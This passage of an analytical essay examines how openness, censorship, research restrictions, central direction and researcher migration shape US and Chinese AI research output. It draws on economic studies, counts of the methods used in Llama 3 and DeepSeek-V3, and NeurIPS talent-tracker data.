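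Restricting one side of a collaboration can therefore hurt both. Jia and colleagues found that the fields hit hardest by the NIH investigations also grew more slowly in the US and China than in 48 other countries. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, scientists in both countries published less in those fields than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020. This is only a correlation across fields. Still, it matters for forecasting which of the two countries will lead, because a policy can slow both without changing their order, and the country that gains may be an unrestricted third one.

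The restrictions did not stop China's rise in science. The number of papers Chinese researchers published in top journals kept growing, though Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that it reached about 60,000 in 2021 when it would have reached 72,000 without the restrictions. Researchers in China have also come to rely less on foreign partners. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers written entirely within China rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025, and their citation impact rose from 0.85 times the world average to about 1.01. China's papers with foreign co-authors were cited much more, at 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average between 2018 and 2022, though strong researchers are also more likely to have foreign partners.

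### Two older shocks

The First World War disrupted scientific contact far more thoroughly than the China Initiative did. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners were largely cut off from each other's new work, and the Allies kept up a boycott after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, compares scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on frontier research from their own side.

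The scientists who had relied on foreign work later published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. The loss was twice as large for those who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research as for those who had relied on the most-cited 3%. This suggests that access to a few outstanding papers matters much more than access to the bulk of the literature. If so, a government could block much foreign information with little harm to its science, as long as the best papers still got through.

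In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. The orders covered more than 11,000 patent applications and barred the inventors from disclosing their inventions. The office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared firms and fields of technology that the orders had affected to different degrees. Firms under the orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders were lifted. The orders also slowed later inventions that would have built on the secret ones, and made it harder to bring the secret inventions to market. However, they appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

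These results support both hypotheses about openness. Secrecy slowed the field, as advocates of openness would expect, but it also protected what it was meant to protect. A modern AI company that keeps a training method secret would avoid much of the harm to inventors that Gross measured, because it can still use the method and sell the resulting model, while the wartime orders stopped inventors from selling their inventions freely. The company's secrecy mainly harms outsiders who would have built on the method.

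### Whether the results apply to AI

None of these studies isolates machine learning, and the Google results probably transfer badly to it. In 2010 Chinese economists lost their best means of finding foreign papers, which were spread across hundreds of journals. Machine learning researchers in mainland China have much less need of a search engine, because nearly every important new paper in their field appears on one server, arXiv, which they can still read. They can also still use GitHub, where the field shares much of its code. China's censors also care far more about what chatbots tell the public than about what engineers read on optimisation.

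The loss for these researchers is therefore likely to be well below 28%, and it could be close to zero. The First World War study also suggests a small loss, since the best published AI papers still reach these researchers. Economists who had published in leading journals had no measurable loss, which supports the same conclusion. The most-cited quarter of economists had heavy losses, which suggests a larger effect, but they had lost a tool that AI researchers can more easily do without.

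Even if the firewall reduced each researcher's output by the full 28%, a government that doubled the number of researchers would still raise total output by 44%, because $2 \times 0.72 = 1.44$. Hussinger and Palladini warned that researchers in China might lose touch with the frontier and lag persistently behind, but this has not happened in AI. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2025 was well above its share of all AI papers, while the United States and the European Union each had a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of all papers. Citations depend partly on the size and habits of a national research community, so this does not prove that Chinese papers are better, but it would be surprising if researchers there had lost touch with foreign work.

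The collaboration results probably transfer better, because a paper rarely contains everything its authors know and an experienced partner can supply the rest. Aghion and colleagues do not name computer science among the hardest-hit fields in China, but international ties in AI have weakened. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of machine learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to fewer papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers. Such joint AI papers had grown about fourfold from 2010 to 2021, but by only 2.1% in 2021. For frontier models, the movement of experienced staff between laboratories may matter more than co-authorship, but co-authorship data do not capture it.

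Hussinger and Palladini found that mainland economists' references to work less than three years old fell by more after 2010 than those of economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A similar comparison could help show whether the firewall slows AI researchers. An analyst could measure how long researchers on the mainland take to cite a new foreign preprint, compared with researchers in Hong Kong or Singapore. If the typical delay were 60 days on the mainland and 58 in Hong Kong, the firewall would have almost no effect on how soon researchers learn of new work. If it were 120 days against 58, the older results would deserve much more weight.

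Besides counting citations, the analyst would need to measure how many months a Chinese laboratory takes to use a foreign method in its own model, for both published and secret methods. Citations alone are not enough because Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited new American work less but did not publish less. Quick adoption of published methods and slow rediscovery of secret ones would mean that foreign laboratories' secrecy holds Chinese laboratories back more than Chinese censorship does. If Chinese laboratories were slow to adopt even published methods, and laboratories with similar computing power in Hong Kong or Singapore were not, that would be evidence that the firewall was slowing the Chinese laboratories.

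## Central direction: university leaders, state demand and national programmes

China's government filters information, and it also appoints the people who run universities, buys AI for its police, and announces which sciences it wants to lead in. These are forms of central direction, which democracies use too. For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the early work behind the internet.

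### University leaders and their professors

The head of a Chinese university department allocates money, decides promotions and can dismiss staff without a review of their merits. Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022), in *Power and the Direction of Research*, asked whether professors change what they study to suit a new head. They collected papers from 1990 to 2019 by about 42,000 researchers in the social science departments, including law, history and Marxism, of 109 leading universities.

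To measure how alike two papers are, they turned each abstract into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The number for a word is

$$\text{frequency in the abstract} \times \log\frac{1}{\text{share of all abstracts containing the word}}$$

With natural logarithms, a word that appears in half of all abstracts has a weight of 0.7, while a word that appears in one abstract in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. Multiplying the two lists word by word and adding up the results gives the similarity score, so two papers score high mainly if they share rare words. For each year, Acemoglu and colleagues compared each paper a professor published that year with each paper the leader had published so far, and kept the highest score. They followed each professor-leader pair from three years before the leader took office to four years after.

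Similarity rose by about 7% almost immediately after the leader took office and stayed up for at least four years. The rise equals 81% of the usual similarity between two colleagues who do not write papers together. Similarity had not risen beforehand, so it is unlikely that universities were simply choosing leaders whose topics were already spreading through the department.

Professors did not move their research towards that of new leaders in the same discipline at other universities, or of winners of the education ministry's top research award, as they should have if they were only following academic fashion. They moved about three times as far towards Communist Party secretaries, who often have a veto over personnel decisions, as towards academic heads, though this estimate is noisy because few secretaries have an academic record. In Singapore, a change of department head had no such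 effect. Singapore also censors a good deal, so this is some evidence that power over careers causes the shift and that censorship alone would not.

It is harder to tell whether the shift makes research worse, because every department has a leader, so there is no leaderless group for comparison. Acemoglu and colleagues compared leaders who had published more than the median before their appointment with those who had published less. When a less productive leader replaced a more productive one, citations to the professors' later papers fell by 19.7%. The opposite change raised citations by 7.6%, and a change between similarly productive leaders had no effect. All of the change in citations came from the papers most like the leader's own work.

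The gain under a strong leader does not make up for the loss under a weak one. If a department's papers had 100 citations, the count would fall to about 80 under a weak leader and recover only to about 86 under the next strong one, since $100 \times 0.803 \times 1.076 \approx 86$. This fits their finding that the damage grows as a professor goes through several changes of leader.

Some of the convergence may come from leaders moving into their professors' topics. Jia, Nie and Xiao (2019), in *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, found that economists who became deans published 0.7 more papers a year. The extra papers came from work with colleagues at the same university and tended to stray from the dean's earlier field. Such moves would also raise the similarity score, because it includes a leader's newest papers. That would still be a misuse of power, but it would do less to change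 what the department studies.

The effect is probably weaker in AI. It was smallest in the top-ranked departments, and it tended to be larger in disciplines that had suffered more persecution during the Cultural Revolution, which hit the humanities and social sciences harder than engineering. Lind's account of selective opening also implies that the regime gives engineers more freedom than it gives historians. China's frontier models come from companies, whose staff do not need a dean's approval for promotion. In 2022 Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that few AI breakthroughs were coming from Chinese universities or companies, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 less than two and a half years later.

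### The state as a customer

A government can also steer research by buying its results. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition and found that political control and innovation reinforced each other. David Yang worked on both this and the university study, but this finding is much more favourable to central direction.

Beraja and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because other factors, such as a fast-growing local economy, could increase both unrest and purchases,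 they also used local weather as an instrument for unrest, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

Police purchases of facial recognition appear to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, and about half the effect where they had also bought more cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no measurable difference.

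The suppliers gained too. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first police contract came just after a quarter of above-median unrest. Over the next two years these firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49% increase, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. The firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large change in an industry with only 176 known export deals.

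Any government contract might have helped these firms, so Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers still produced about 10 more products. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the firm and of the contract, the advantage shrank to about 4, and in one of two versions of this estimate it was indistinguishable from zero. They consider the adjustment too strict, because a large contract is one of the ways the state helps.

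### Why facial recognition may be a special case

Beraja and colleagues describe the new products they studied as mostly micro-inventions, the economic historian Joel Mokyr's term for improvements to existing techniques. A foundational method such as the transformer is much closer to what Mokyr calls macro-inventions, the rarer ideas that open up a new line of work. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts hurt other facial recognition firms, but they had no data on the rest of AI, so they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from it.

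Facial recognition also suits a government customer unusually well. The police know what they want and can easily check whether a system finds the right face, whereas nobody could have ordered a transformer before it was invented. The state also controls the scarce input, which is data on large populations. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people, and no private company could collect such data by itself. Language models learn largely from books, web pages and code, and the state has no comparable exclusive store of these. Finally, facial recognition makes a ruler safer, while a chatbot that answers political questions freely might do the opposite, so the government has reasons to restrict chatbots as well as to buy them.

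Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that authoritarian control hurts creativity in general but helps deep learning by supplying large datasets. They suggest that the United States might keep its lead if progress depends on new ideas, but that China might overtake it if progress depends on more data. The distinction is sensible, but calling data the most important resource for improving AI seems to underrate computing power, which accounts for much of the gap between inventing a method and using it at the frontier.

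Some of the benefit could still reach general AI, because engineers change jobs and revenue from police contracts can pay for other research. But Zhou and colleagues found that China was already specialising in computer vision in the 2000s, before most of these contracts existed, so state demand probably strengthened an existing speciality. Beraja and colleagues say that China's AI innovation is not mainly rooted in repression. They also cite military research in the United States and Israel as examples of state support for innovation in democracies.

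### A national plan for science

In 2006 China's government adopted a long-term plan to make the country a scientific superpower by 2050. In a June 2026 European Central Bank working paper, *The rise of China in academic research*, Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov tried to measure what the plan achieved. They used 327,628 articles published between 2000 and 2022 in 40 leading journals and split the credit among countries as Wagner and Jonkers did.

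The plan targeted physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and gave much less attention to mathematics and economics. Cozariuc and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis of China's output per person relative to the rest of the world, with mathematics and economics as the comparison group. They estimated that after 2006 China published on average 26% more in the targeted fields than it otherwise would have, and that by 2022 the gap was about 85%. There was no such gap before 2006.

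| Share of articles in leading journals | China, 2000–2005 | China, 2017–2022 | US, 2000–2005 | US, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (targeted) | 2.4% | 36.4% | 45.8% | 20.8% |
| Physics (targeted) | 2.1% | 23.5% | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Biology (targeted) | 0.8% | 11.9% | 51.8% | 42.3% |
| Medicine (targeted) | 0.3% | 4.4% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | 1.2% | 5.3% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Economics | 0.2% | 1.8% | 76.3% | 63.9% |

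China has made very large gains in chemistry and physics. However, its share of medicine, which was a target, is still smaller than its share of mathematics, which was not a target. Economics was not a priority but grew about eightfold, although from almost nothing.

The choice of journals may have exaggerated the result. Three of the four physics journals specialise in materials science. Cozariuc and colleagues also chose the journals using rankings they consulted in 2026, so a journal could have been included because Chinese papers had raised its ranking.

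The comparison fields also differ in how much money they need. Chemists need expensive laboratories and economists mostly don't, so a large increase in research funding would help chemistry more than economics even if nobody in government chose the topics. *Scientific Competition between Countries* (2019) reports a stable relationship between a country's share of world science and its share of public research spending from 1996 to 2015, and that this accounts for China's catch-up. If so, the amount of money explains most of China's rise, and central direction mainly influenced which fields benefited.

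Cozariuc and colleagues conclude that the state can successfully lead innovation from the top down. A sceptic can accept their numbers but object that they show capacity rather than invention, since publication counts have the same weakness as patent counts. Cozariuc and colleagues take no position on whether China spent the money efficiently or can sustain its rise. They mention a perception that the strategy came at the expense of fundamental research, and report that the government responded by setting a target of spending at least 8% of its research budget on basic research.

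Career incentives could widen the gap between capacity and invention. Isabelle Feng of the Asia Centre, a think tank, argues in *Those lamenting the lag in Western research risk falling into the trap* that China judges academics mainly by how many papers they publish. But publishing just to raise the count can't explain much of the growth in these selective journals, and China's citations grew faster than its papers.

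A country with more well-trained and well-equipped chemists has more chances to discover something new, so the reply is also too strong if it means that capacity and invention are unrelated. The larger limitation for AI is that the six fields don't include computer science, so the paper is evidence about AI only by analogy.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan, a democracy, made the best-known government attempt to choose the future of AI. From 1982 to 1992 its trade ministry funded the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to produce a new kind of computer. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

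ICOT, the institute that ran the project, expected the central function of future computers to be drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge, according to its *Aim of the Project*. Its engineers would write software in a logic programming language, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a programmer might supply the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and the rule that if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, the first is in the third. The computer can then conclude that Kyoto is in Asia. ICOT built machines that carried out many such steps in parallel.

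The plan left out learning from data, which is how today's models get their abilities. Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, midway through the project, but the ministry started its own neural network programme only in the 1990s, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*. The reliance on special hardware did not last. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* reports that a follow-on project, begun in April 1993, moved the software to ordinary Unix machines.

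Whether the project failed depends on which goal it is judged by. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the technical goal as parallel inference, which is much narrower than building intelligent machines, and the project did quite well at it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel computing. The project also produced a new method within its chosen area when the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro invented the language Concurrent Prolog during a visit to ICOT in 1982.

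The project combined central direction with a good deal of publication openness. It received foreign visitors and gave its software away at the end, so secrecy can't explain why it missed neural networks.

The Fifth Generation project is weak evidence that governments can't pick winners, though people often cite it as proof. Many American companies and researchers made a similar choice in the 1980s by building expert systems, which also relied on hand-written rules. The project was also small. Its budget averaged about ¥5 billion a year, while Akarinohon puts research spending by the whole Japanese electronics industry at ¥2,150 billion in 1990, about 400 times as much. If Japan was late to neural networks, its companies' choices probably mattered more than the ministry's.

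Ambitious programmes also usually fail, whoever runs them. Suppose independent groups succeed at such a project 10% of the time, and a forecaster thinks central direction is equally likely to halve this chance or leave it unchanged. A directed programme would then fail 95% of the time if direction halves the chance and 90% of the time if it does not. After one failure, the forecaster should raise the probability that direction halves the chance from 50% to only $0.95/(0.95+0.90) \approx 51\%$. One success instead would lower it to 33%.

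### What central direction predicts

Central direction predicts fairly well how fast researchers will progress towards a target that others have already shown to be reachable. Leading chemistry journals and working face recognition systems existed before China set out to excel in these areas. Central direction also predicts which topics people work on. The evidence on where new methods come from is much thinner, since none of these studies counts foundational methods, and in theory central direction could help or hinder their development.

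Suppose that ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, that only one works, and that a country has ten research groups. If each group picks an approach at random, the chance that at least one picks the right one is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. If a ministry puts all ten groups on a single approach, the chance is 10%, although the groups will probably finish sooner if the ministry guesses right. A ministry could instead give each group a different approach and be certain to cover the right one. The risk comes from putting every group on one approach, which central direction makes easy but does not require.

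Independence also stops helping if testing any one approach takes all ten groups' resources. Ten independent groups would then all fail, while the ministry would still have its 10% chance. If AI experiments keep getting more expensive, as Barnett's figures suggest, central direction may become less of a handicap than it was when the field's main ideas were cheap to test.

A company whose chief executive decides what to train is also centrally directed, and companies now do most frontier AI research. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest studying firms in the same way as universities, by linking their patents to their managers' priorities. Having several well-funded groups that choose their own research protects a country from a bad bet. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but China also has such groups in DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A forecaster would learn more from how much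 these companies' bets differ, and how far Beijing overrides their choices, than from the Chinese government's preference for planning.

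## Counting who invented the methods in today's language models

None of the studies of central direction counted foundational methods, but researchers can do so by listing the techniques in a leading language model and tracing each one to the people who introduced it. In two such counts, from 2023 and 2025, American companies invented most of the methods. The counts are much weaker evidence about openness, because they can't include methods that their inventors have kept secret.

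### Google's early lead

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, took their list of innovations from a survey of large language models. The list covered pretraining, in which a model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and post-training, in which developers then teach it to follow instructions. For each innovation, they found the paper that first introduced it and noted where its authors worked. They then checked the papers for the ten language models with the most training compute, among those publicly documented by June 2023, to see which models used the innovation. An innovation that none of the ten used would score nothing, even if it was widely cited.

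Developers adopted Google's innovations most often. These included the transformer and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. They adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often, and Meta and DeepMind came next. (Cottier and colleagues treated DeepMind as separate from Google because it had run fairly independently until 2023.)

Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of AI publications, but most Chinese companies had far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. SenseTime was the exception, with 37 per author, compared with 26 at Microsoft and 47 at DeepMind. Cottier and colleagues caution that much Chinese research appears in places their database doesn't cover.

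Their data also suggest that the number of papers a company publishes is a poor guide to who builds the largest models. OpenAI had the fewest publications of the 23 companies they compared, at 163, but had carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4. Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication counts, but they estimated that its Claude 2 was the third-largest run up to then. Meta published prolifically, but its largest runs were always at least six times smaller than the frontier. A forecaster in 2023 who ranked companies by publications would have put Microsoft near the top and left out Anthropic, which had the top-ranked model in March 2026 according to Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Citations per paper were a better guide, with OpenAI averaging 125, Google 43 and Baidu 19.

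### Thirty-six methods in two open-weight models

Barnett looked at newer models but only at pretraining. He listed the methods in Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and in DeepSeek-V3, including those the developers had carried over from earlier versions. He kept to methods the developers had actually used, and labelled each one by sector and country. The table adds up his labels. Its right-hand column leaves out methods that a developer invented for itself. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods in V3, and the papers Barnett cites show that Meta invented four of the 24 in Llama 3. (Five methods appear in both models.)

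| Origin of the method | All 36 methods | Without the developers' own (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 29 | 20 |
| Universities | 7 | 7 |
| United States alone | 22 | 18 |
| United States with another country | 2 | 2 |
| China | 6 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Canada, Germany, Singapore | 1 each | 1 each |

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, so his list probably overstates the Chinese share. If the developers' own methods are excluded, the only Chinese entry left is the rotary position embedding, which both models use to encode word order.

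Leaving out everything DeepSeek invented is a bit harsh, though, because its five methods all date from 2024 and Meta had little or no time to adopt them for Llama 3, released that year. However, two of the five are DeepSeek's tests or versions of ideas that US researchers had already published, in one case with French colleagues. China's fair share of the methods in these two models is probably between 4% (1 of 27) and 17% (6 of 36).

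A share at the bottom of that range would be unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose Chinese organisations had been inventing a fifth of the field's useful methods. If each of the 27 were an independent draw, the chance of finding one Chinese method or none would be

$$0.8^{27} + 27 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{26} \approx 2\%$$

The 27 methods aren't really independent draws, since a few companies supplied several each. Google's researchers alone wrote the papers behind at least six. Still, the American lead in this period looks real.

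Information freedom is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Zhou and colleagues found early Chinese strength in computer vision, so a count of methods in image recognition might come out differently. The count also roughly reflects who was inventing methods five years ago, and any Chinese improvement since then would barely show up in it. Half of the 27 borrowed methods date from 2021 or earlier, because a method has to spread before it appears in someone else's model.

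Barnett's list is better evidence about how knowledge spreads. Of the 12 methods DeepSeek borrowed for V3, 11 came from outside China: seven from the United States (one of these jointly with France), two from Britain, and one each from Germany and Singapore. DeepSeek, working in one of the world's most heavily censored countries, built a then state-of-the-art open model mostly from published foreign research, plus some good ideas of its own, as one would expect from Kai-Fu Lee's argument about newcomers.

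### Why the methods should not count equally

Barnett's list gives the transformer the same weight as warp specialisation, a 2014 technique for programming graphics chips. Equal weighting suits his purpose, which was to study what research costs, but it is a poor way to decide who contributed most.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which innovations made pretraining more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made it 22,000 times more efficient per FLOP between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations from small models to measure how much each one helped, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

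Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at several scales. The benefit of switching to the transformer depended on how much compute they used, whereas many other innovations helped about equally at every scale. After extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times. Scale-dependent innovations made up close to 90% of it, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. That is roughly $6930^{0.9} \approx 2{,}900$ times from the scale-dependent innovations and $6930^{0.1} \approx 2.4$ times from all the others together.

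If that is right, who invented the transformer matters far more than who invented most of the other 35 methods. That leaves much less evidence on openness, because one invention by one company can't establish a correlation.

The true split may be less lopsided, because efficiency per FLOP leaves out the methods for spreading training over thousands of chips. Nine of Barnett's 36 methods do this, and the very large training runs where the transformer's advantage is greatest would be impossible without them.

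### Papers, patents and notable models

Most published country rankings use broader counts, and China does much better in some of them. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%. Both figures are too low because the database gave no country for 39% of the papers. Among the rest, China's share was about 29% and America's about 12%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, which splits credit for joint papers between countries, puts China at nearly 36% in 2025, based on provisional data.

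China has nearly caught up with the United States in the most-cited papers too. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 64 had an author in the United States and 33 had one in China. For 2024 the figures were 46 and 41. Many of these papers have authors in several countries, so the two numbers overlap.

The United States still leads in building models. Stanford HAI, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems* (2026), a model is notable if it improved on the state of the art, was highly cited, had more than a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than $1 million to train.

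Some reports give 50 and 30 instead. Those numbers come from the first version of a chapter of the same survey, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which used the database as of 12 February 2026. The revised report uses the database as of 22 April, and the Stanford HAI web page for the chapter gives the same figures, so 59 and 35 are current. The ratio between the countries hardly changed.

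| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12% | 74% |
| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 of 102 | 35 of 102 |
| Methods that Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 borrowed | 20 of 27 | 1 of 27 |

A forecaster could use this table to support almost any view of the race. China's lead is largest in patents and papers, which a country can increase fairly easily by adding people and money. America's lead is largest in borrowed methods, which is the measure closest to foundational invention but also reflects the oldest work. Of the five measures, the model count is most relevant to who has the strongest AI industry now, although a model that cost $1 million to train can count as notable while being far from the frontier.

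### Companies and universities

Companies invented 29 of Barnett's 36 methods (81%), although they wrote just 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 68% for universities. Companies also built 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025, while universities built two by themselves. Universities publish nearly everything they discover, so publication openness alone does not seem to be enough to produce foundational methods.

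Resources explain part of this. By Barnett's figures, 17 of the 29 company methods took more than $10^{21}$ FLOP of experiments to develop, but only one of the seven university methods did. Another eight company methods needed almost no computation in total, but most of them needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One 2021 method for training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

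The labels also understate what universities contributed. Cottier and colleagues credit layer normalisation to Google, but all three of its inventors worked at the University of Toronto, and only one, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked at Google. Both counts credit the paper that introduced a technique, not the earlier academic work behind it. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, found that in language processing from 2000 to 2022, academia's dominance weakened during major technological shifts and knowledge flowed more evenly in both directions. This suggests the two sectors depend on each other more than a simple tally implies.

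Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while their share of notable models kept growing. It seems far more likely that they stopped publishing their best research than that their research became much worse in two years.

### How secrecy distorts the counts

A method gets into a catalogue like Barnett's only if its inventor publishes it and the developer of a well-documented model reports using it. Closed laboratories often do neither. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not describe the model's architecture or training method, so outsiders could not check which innovations the model used. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 81 of 102 notable models and made it open source for four.

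Visibility bias can reverse a ranking of laboratories. If a closed laboratory invents 30 methods and publishes three, while an open one invents 10 and publishes nine, a count of published methods will make the open laboratory look three times as inventive as the closed one. An analyst could correct this by dividing each laboratory's count by the share of its methods it published, but outsiders don't know that share.

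Cottier and colleagues date an innovation from its earliest publication. This is the only practical rule, but it can widen the apparent gap between open and closed laboratories, because a secret method is credited to whoever publishes it first. If the open laboratory later rediscovered and published three of the closed one's secret methods, the apparent count would become 12 to three.

The bias has different effects for different kinds of openness. Between laboratories, it favours the belief that publication openness goes with invention. Between the United States and China, it currently does the reverse. In 2025 nearly all leading Chinese models were open while American frontier models remained closed, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, so recent catalogues will miss more American inventions than Chinese ones. The American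 lead in borrowed methods is probably underestimated, if anything, while the apparent success of open laboratories may be an illusion.

Counts of papers have the same problem. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis* suggests that America's share of AI papers has fallen partly because researchers moved to company labs, whose work is less likely to appear in the database.

It is hard to say how many inventions are missing. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which outsiders can examine, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. But the closed laboratories' lead could come from greater computing power as well as secret methods, so we can't infer the number of secret methods from the gap.

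Interviews might help. Barnett suggests asking researchers how much computation goes into experiments that never appear in papers. An interviewer could also show former employees of closed laboratories a list of 20 methods that open laboratories had published, and ask only how many their employer was already using when each was published. If the typical answer were two, the published record would be a decent guide to who invented methods first, but if it were 12, the record would be badly misleading. Confidentiality agreements would stop some people from answering, though a single number would reveal much less than a description of any method.

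### Newer models and post-training

Barnett left out post-training and proposed extending his catalogue to cover it and other open models. Nobody seems to have published such a catalogue yet. The closest work from 2026 is Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which compares the designs of ten open-weight models released in January and February, eight of them from Chinese laboratories.

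A catalogue of post-training methods would probably credit OpenAI with instruction tuning, as Cottier and colleagues did, and DeepSeek with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method well suited to teaching models to reason. China would therefore do better in this catalogue than in one limited to older pretraining methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites GRPO and multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method on Barnett's list, as evidence of great research taste at a laboratory short of computing power.

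DeepSeek is also selective about what it publishes. The European Open Source AI Index notes that DeepSeek described GRPO openly, which let others adopt it, but kept its high-quality dataset somewhat obscure. An analyst counting published methods can therefore include GRPO but not the dataset. Developers of open models often treat their data as the valuable part and say little about it, which may be why only four of Barnett's 36 methods concern data or the way models break text into pieces.

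Repeating Barnett's exercise on the ten models in Raschka's comparison would give a larger Chinese share, partly because eight of the ten models are Chinese. DeepSeek invented 29% of the methods in V3. If the developers of the eight Chinese models each invented the same share of their models' methods, their own inventions would make up about 23% of all the uses in the catalogue ($0.8 \times 0.29$), even if nobody else had adopted them. It would be fairer to count only the methods that a competitor in another country adopted, since a competitor has no reason to favour the inventor. Of the 20 methods that Llama 3 borrowed, one was Chinese.

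## Where AI researchers come from and where they go

Counts of who invented AI methods credit each method to its inventors' employer and leave out where the inventors trained. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that only 31% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China. Some of the American lead may therefore come from researchers moving to the United States, and a forecaster might hope to spot the next leader early by watching where researchers go.

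### How a talent tracker works

Those percentages come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a survey by MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, its staff randomly sampled papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine learning conferences. The 2019 sample had 175 papers by 675 authors, and the 2022 sample had 186 papers by 867 authors. The staff then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's undergraduate university, graduate university and current employer.

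The country of the first degree stands in for nationality, so a student from Shanghai who earns a first degree in Michigan counts as American. The country of work is where the author's job is, even if the employer is based elsewhere, so an engineer at Tencent's American office counts as working in the United States.

Each survey has a margin of error of 7 percentage points. A change between two surveys has a margin of about $\sqrt{7^2 + 7^2} \approx 10$ points, so smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

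MacroPolo preferred conference papers to citations because researchers can inflate citation counts, for example by agreeing to cite each other. But a sample of authors misses people who have stopped publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. A tracker based on papers will therefore undercount any laboratory that hires good researchers and keeps their work private, so visibility bias affects counts of people as well as methods.

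### The tracker's results for 2019 and 2022

The table combines the results in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) with the shares that Sheehan and Zhuang give for each country's institutions.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
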